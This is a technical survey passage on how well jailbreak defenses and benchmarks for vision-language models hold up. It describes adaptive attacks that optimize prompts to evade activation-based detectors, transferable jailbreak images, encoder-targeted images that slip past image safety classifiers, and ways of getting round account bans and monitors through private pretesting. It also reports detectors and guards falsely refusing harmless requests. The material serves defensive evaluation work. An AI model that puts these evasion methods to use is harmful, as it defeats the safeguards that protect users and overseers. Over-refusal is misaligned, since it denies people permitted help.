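Detectors for text models have a similar problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, set the thresholds of several detectors to give about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts containing alarming words, like a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. False alarms rose from 4% to 55% for SelfDefend, which asks a language model to judge the prompt, and from 5% to 32% for HSF, a classifier that uses the model's activations. For HiddenDetect, they rose only from 5% to 6%.

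Training on such prompts reduced false alarms, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught. For SaP, another detector that uses activations, false alarms on these prompts fell from 3% to 1%, while the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

Benchmarks of ordinary questions can also reveal a detector's false alarms, if the detector is sensitive enough to react to those questions. In *MMJ-Bench*, JailGuard cut Qwen-VL's MM-Vet score from 0.492 to 0.246 and the smaller MiniGPT-4's from 0.227 to 0.044. AdaShield-A halved LLaVA-1.5's score but raised LLaVA-1.6's. These scores combine refusals with wrong answers, so a developer can't tell from a drop which one to fix.

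### Six benchmarks against the old rules

The table applies some of the rules for testing image defenses to six benchmarks, as their papers describe them.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Optimized through a defense? | Scoring | Check of the judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Static | No; tests one safety prompt | Average | Three engineers compared GPT-4's verdicts with their own | Not measured |
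| JailBreakV-28K | Static | No; tests no defenses | ASR only | Not stated | Not measured |
| MMJ-Bench | Six methods; optimized images come from stand-in models or queries | None described | Per attack and average | Not stated; compares two automatic judges | Only through MM-Vet scores |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 13 methods, of which defenses face four | No; white-box attacks run only on an undefended model | Per attack | Not stated | Not stated |
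| MMJailBench | Static | No; tests no defenses | Average, and by factor | Human experts | Not measured |
| Omni-UBench | Static | No | Detection rates, averaged over datasets | No judge needed; models and people labeled the inputs | Measured directly |

(The JailBreakV-28K row follows the descriptions in *OmniSafeBench-MM* and *Omni-UBench*, which don't cover checks of its judge.)

None of the six uses best-of-suite scoring. Weng and colleagues come close when they note that every VLM they tested has a high ASR on at least one attack, so combining attacks could break any of them. But they tested each defense only on the kind of image it was designed for, AdaShield on readable images and CIDER on optimized ones. This is fair to the developers, but an attacker facing AdaShield can send an optimized image.

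*OmniSafeBench-MM* shows how much the choice of scoring matters. On GPT-4o, JailGuard had the lowest ASR of 13 defenses against CS-DJ, cutting it from 23.0% to 3.1%, but it barely lowered the ASR of MML, from 56.6% to 56.1%. An attacker who can choose either attack will therefore succeed on at least 56.1% of requests.

QGuard, which checks inputs by asking a VLM a set of questions about them, had much more even results across the four attacks. Its ASRs were 18.7%, 2.6%, 0.1% and 1.1%, an average of 5.6%. If all four attacks used the same requests, its best-of-suite ASR would be between 18.7% and 22.5%, which is good for a static test. However, the paper reports no tests on harmless requests, so QGuard may have stopped MML by blocking every scrambled message, including harmless ones.

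White-box attacks in *OmniSafeBench-MM* had attack success rates of 15% to 63% on MiniGPT-4, but the paper doesn't report running any of them against a defended model. Jailbreak benchmarks usually reuse images and prompts made beforehand. This is their main difference from image classifier leaderboards, where AutoAttack makes new adversarial images for every network it tests.

### What fixed tests are good for

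Fixed tests can compare models, and a carefully designed one can also help explain why they fail. The best example is *MMJailBench* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Most benchmarks change the request, wording and picture all at once, so nobody can tell which of them made an attack work. *MMJailBench* combines every option with every other:

- 272 harmful requests
- 6 ways of framing them, such as an academic analysis, a story or an outline to complete
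- 5 kinds of related image, such as a dangerous scene, an identity card or an authorization document
- 2 ways of delivering the instruction, as text or as text drawn in the image

That makes 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases. The 16 VLMs tested had average ASRs from 2.17% (GPT-5) to 78.38% (GLM-4.6V). Judge error could not plausibly explain a gap that large. GPT-5 was also the judge, which might have favored it, but its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts (weighted kappa 0.97), and the overall ASR from its judgments was only 0.3 points higher than the ASR from theirs.

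The comparisons change only one factor at a time, so they give some evidence about causes. Without an image, the average ASR was 34.8%. A blank image added 2.2 points and an authorization document added 13.0, so the content of the image mattered more than its presence. On the older VLMs in *MMJ-Bench*, by contrast, a blank image alone added 17 points, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

Drawing the instruction in the image didn't help the attacker on average. ASR was 50.7% for ordinary text and 40.6% for text in images. Some of that gap could come from models misreading the image, so Wang and colleagues also computed a conditional ASR that leaves out inputs the model didn't understand:

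$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

The figures became 50.9% and 42.3%, so misreading explains little of the difference. When Gong and colleagues tested three VLMs from 2023, moving a request into the image made it far more effective. Newer models seem much less vulnerable to this, though the effect still varies a lot between them.

The framing of the request mattered most, and here the average hides a lot:

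| Model | Average ASR | ASR with the most effective framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% | 54.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 91.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 96.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash is safer than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 by average ASR, but less safe against an attacker who always uses the framing that works best on each model. So even a comparison of models depends on which kind of attacker we assume. The data contain 60 versions of every request, and a best-of-suite score over all 60 would be at least as high as the scores in the right-hand column.

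Fixed tests are also easy to repeat. A 1,500-case version of *MMJailBench* gave ASRs within 3.5 points of the full version's and ranked the models almost identically. A developer could run it after every update to check whether a model had become easier to jailbreak with these methods.

### Why they can't certify a defense

A fixed test can show that a defense is bad, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the defense is robust, because attackers can use different inputs. This matters a great deal for defenses, whose developers could have seen the attacks while building them, and less for comparisons of undefended models on attacks that weren't designed for any of them.

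Zhang and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of test can diverge. On Llama 2 7B, they tested detectors first on ordinary attacks made with GCG. They then gave GCG full knowledge of each detector and a combined loss,

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evasion}},$$

where the second term falls as the prompt looks more harmless to that particular detector. For HiddenDetect, for example, it is the similarity between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction. They tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that jailbroke the model most often. These are the shares of attacks that each detector caught:

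| Detector | Ordinary GCG | GCG adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 95% | 76% |

Of the four existing detectors, HSF did worst on the fixed attacks but best on the adapted ones. HiddenDetect did best on the fixed attacks, so a benchmark of fixed attacks would have ranked the wrong detector first and overstated how well it worked. On another model, Vicuna 7B, none of the four caught any of the adapted attacks.

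These attacks all used text, but HiddenDetect was designed for VLMs, and the evasion loss isn't specific to text. An attacker who can submit an image could minimize the same loss by changing its pixels.

MTK's 76% needs more caution than the other figures. MTK flags prompts according to how their nearest neighbors among a set of reference prompts change from layer to layer. Nearest-neighbor rankings have no useful gradient, so the adapted attack had to optimize a smooth substitute based on distances. That is a reasonable first attempt, but developers of image defenses mistook gradient masking for robustness in the same situation. MTK's developers also ran the attack themselves.

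A multimodal benchmark could include adapted attacks too. *OmniSafeBench-MM* has most of the necessary tools, including white-box image attacks and defenses that run on open models. A first step would be to optimize images directly against a VLM fine-tuned on VLGuard, using a loss that scores whole answers, and report the result next to the ASR on the fixed images.

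## Is a defense still useful if an attacker with full access can break it?

It can be, if the likely attackers don't have full access. Most people who try to jailbreak a commercial VLM can only send it images and text, and a defense that takes them weeks to break instead of minutes is worth having. But showing that a defense slows attackers down requires different evidence from showing that it is robust.

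### The case for testing weaker attackers

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the model and all its guards, as often as they like, without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a hosted model can't. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, limits queries, puts several defenses one behind another and can close suspicious accounts. It can also repair a weakness after people start using it. On this view, a defense that fails only against white-box PGD has failed against an attacker who doesn't exist. (The argument doesn't help open models, whose weights anyone can download.)

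OpenAI describes its goal in roughly these terms in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It expects that some universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on many prohibited requests without a redesign, exist for any model, and it wants finding them to take considerable time and effort. For biology and cybersecurity, it uses several layers:

1. The model learns to refuse.
2. In the two larger versions, classifiers watch the model's activations as it writes. They can pause the answer while another check decides whether it is harmful.
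3. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a reasoning model, which can block the answer.
4. Accounts that pass a risk threshold may get a further review, sometimes by a person, which can end in a ban.

On deliberately hard examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved 0%. Layered defenses can therefore stop most of an attack that the model alone fails to resist.

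### Why secrecy is weak evidence

OpenAI got that 0% by rerunning a jailbreak it had already found, after changing the safeguards in response to it. A new search for jailbreaks against the stronger safeguards might succeed more often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did run fresh searches over several rounds as OpenAI made repairs. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round before launch, often within hours, and expects more testing would turn up similar ones. However, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live labels from the classifiers, none of which ordinary users see. There was no comparison group without this access, so nobody can say whether hiding this information delays attackers by hours or months.

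There are also general reasons not to rely on attackers lacking full access. A leaked model is much harder to replace than a leaked password. One skilled person may need weeks to find a jailbreak, but thousands of others can then copy it, so the first attacker's effort is a poor guide to the effort later attackers will need. A defense that is truly robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but a defense may pass a black-box test only because the tester lacked skill or patience. That is why *The Attacker Moves Second* allowed its attacks so much computing power.

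Hiding a model's weights also doesn't stop an attacker from learning through repeated tries. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports four families of automated attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. The attacks that succeeded were mainly those that adapt from one try to the next. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked.

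### Do jailbreak images transfer?

If transfer attacks never worked, hiding the weights would be a good defense against optimized images.

For a while it looked as though they didn't. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. They took harmful requests $q_n$ with helpful answers $y_n$, and looked for one image $x$ that made all the answers likely on every attacked model $m$:

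$$\min_x\ -\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\log p_m(y_n \mid q_n, x)$$

An image made on one VLM always jailbroke that VLM in fewer than 500 steps, but it had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image made on eight VLMs at once jailbroke all eight in about the same number of steps, but still failed on every VLM outside the group.

The exception was VLMs that started from identical parts and had overlapping training data. Attacking one of these models raised a judge's score for harmful help on another from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the score on most targets close to the maximum. A company that lightly retrains a public VLM therefore gets less protection from secrecy than one that builds its own.

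Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable jailbreak images, and said that a different optimization might have changed the result. They suggested that there are so many possible pixel patterns that the search can easily find one that works only on the models it was optimized against.

A newer attack, UltraBreak, takes some of that freedom away. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized one image on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with three changes to the usual method:

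- At every step they shifted, rotated and resized the image at random, much as EOT does, so that only sturdy patterns survived.
- They penalized differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages fine noise.
- They rewarded answers close in meaning to a target answer, instead of one exact wording.

UltraBreak also changes the text, asking the model to give steps and to open its answer in a particular way. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests, and separates the effect of the wording from that of the image.

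| VLM | Plain request | UltraBreak's wording, no image | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (the image was made on it) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, but the image clearly transferred to the other three targets. When Cui and colleagues left out the random changes and the smoothing, the image still worked on 63.3% of requests to the model it was optimized on, but on only 2.3% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL. This suggests that the earlier failures to transfer were at least partly due to weak attacks.

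The evidence is weaker for commercial models. On GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average attack success rate was 32.3% with UltraBreak and 20.0% without an attack. All three are small models from 2024 or 2025, and the test left out the most harmful requests. The percentages suggest a sample of about 50 requests per model, which is too few to be sure of the gain on any one model. The test also didn't try the attack's wording without its image, so part of the 12-point gain may not come from the image.

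An attacker may not need transfer. On another set of requests, UltraBreak averaged 71.1% across five VLMs it hadn't trained on, and FigStep averaged 66.5%. FigStep needs no gradients or stand-in model, so hiding a model's weights doesn't protect it against attacks of this kind.

### Why misperception transfers better

Attacks that make a VLM misread a picture are already a practical problem for large commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues used a method that researchers proposed in 2016. Starting from a photo $x_0$, they looked for a nearly identical image that several public CLIP encoders $f$ place close to some other target picture:

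$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_f \cos\big(f(x),\ f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

These images could also make a model name a specific other person, not just hide who was in a photo. This is harder, and it worked 22% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% on Llama 4 Maverick, 49% on Qwen 3.6 Plus and 54% on Grok 4.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 weren't in that test because they refuse to identify people. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photos of famous historical events to move them toward the phrase "fake news", then asked models whether the events were real. GPT-5.4 called them fake in 67.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Eight photos are a small sample, but the attack didn't require access to either model's weights.

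The two goals require different changes to an image. Vision encoders from different companies learn to give similar vectors to pictures of similar things, so a change that makes a photo look like a doll to several public encoders will probably work on a hidden one too. The language model then answers as if the photo showed a doll, and the attacker has no refusal to overcome.

A jailbreak image has to pass through the connector and stop the language model from refusing, and both parts differ from model to model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that VLMs share text as a common input, while an image acts more like a direct change to one model's activations. In its experiments, optimized text did transfer between VLMs from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. UltraBreak fits this explanation fairly well, because its random shifts and rotations produced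 shapes that look like text, which VLMs of every family learn to read.

Misperception attacks work less well on images that contain real text. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 instead of 8/255. Someone who looks closely may also see the changes.

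Safety training doesn't help here, because the model follows its rules but misidentifies the image. A guard that checks images has the same weakness. Two commercial detectors rated ten explicit pictures as pornographic with over 98% confidence on average. After small changes designed to make the pictures register as a doll or a teddy bear, both rated them neutral with over 90% confidence. Three commercial image generators that had refused to redraw the originals accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the target, and their drawings kept the explicit content. This is probably because the safety check relies on the encoder's vectors while the generator works from the visible picture. The attack is less useful against a chatbot, because a VLM that also misidentifies the picture as a doll can't give useful help with what it really shows.

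### Repeated tries and closed accounts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries succeed about 63% of the time.

Real tries aren't independent, so the true success rate could be lower or higher than 63%. If a 1% average means that the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, retrying doesn't help. But an attack that adapts after each failure, as MAMJ does, can succeed more than 63% of the time.

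Account bans change the sum. Suppose that each failed try has a probability $d$ of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 10%, this is about 9%, far below 63%. But with ten accounts, the attacker's chance is back to about 62%. The ban makes accounts the attacker's main limit instead of queries, so its value depends on how hard new accounts are to get. Bans work much better for a provider that checks identities than for one that asks only for an email address.

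Bans also work only if the provider notices the failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to fool a chatbot on social media can test images beforehand through a private account or the model's API. If a defense stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who tests about 45 independent variants has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to post only that one. The test queries are ordinary questions about ordinary-looking photos, so a monitor has little to flag.

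### What developers test

OpenAI's system cards give separate results for images. In four categories, including extremism and self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to between 97.5% and 99.9% of prohibited requests that combined text and an image. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports generally better results on the same tests. Its description of these tests doesn't mention an attacker who optimizes the image or changes it after a refusal, so they mostly measure whether the model recognizes a prohibited request.

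The jailbreak tests in the same document are much more demanding. The attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns, and they are quite different from the attackers used in training. If an attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$, which is the worst-case scoring that image researchers recommended in 2019. The tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure one layer at a time. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The description of the multi-turn test doesn't mention images, so an obvious next step would be to let the same attackers send them.

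Anthropic has reported some of its results in terms of attacker effort. Its constitutional classifiers are guards trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although that version of the guards refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then put a more practical version online for about a week with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

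This claim is more useful than "robust" because a reader can compare the hours with how long an attacker might be willing to spend. The second result also shows how much the answer can change with a new version and a new group of participants. Neither test reported attacks through images, so the hours don't measure resistance to multimodal jailbreaks.

Anthropic made a similar claim in 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which hands requests to a weaker model when a classifier flags them. According to Heal Security, a cybersecurity news site, the company said more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. Within days, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass that used several coordinated agents. Anthropic disputed this, and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* suggests that such disputes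 usually come from different definitions of a jailbreak.

A total number of hours also doesn't show how skilled the testers were or how long each one worked. A thousand hours could be one expert working full-time for six months or a thousand beginners trying for an hour each, and the expert is far more likely to find something new. For a VLM, the claim should also include whether testers could send any image, whether they had tools to optimize one on public models, and how many accounts they could use up.
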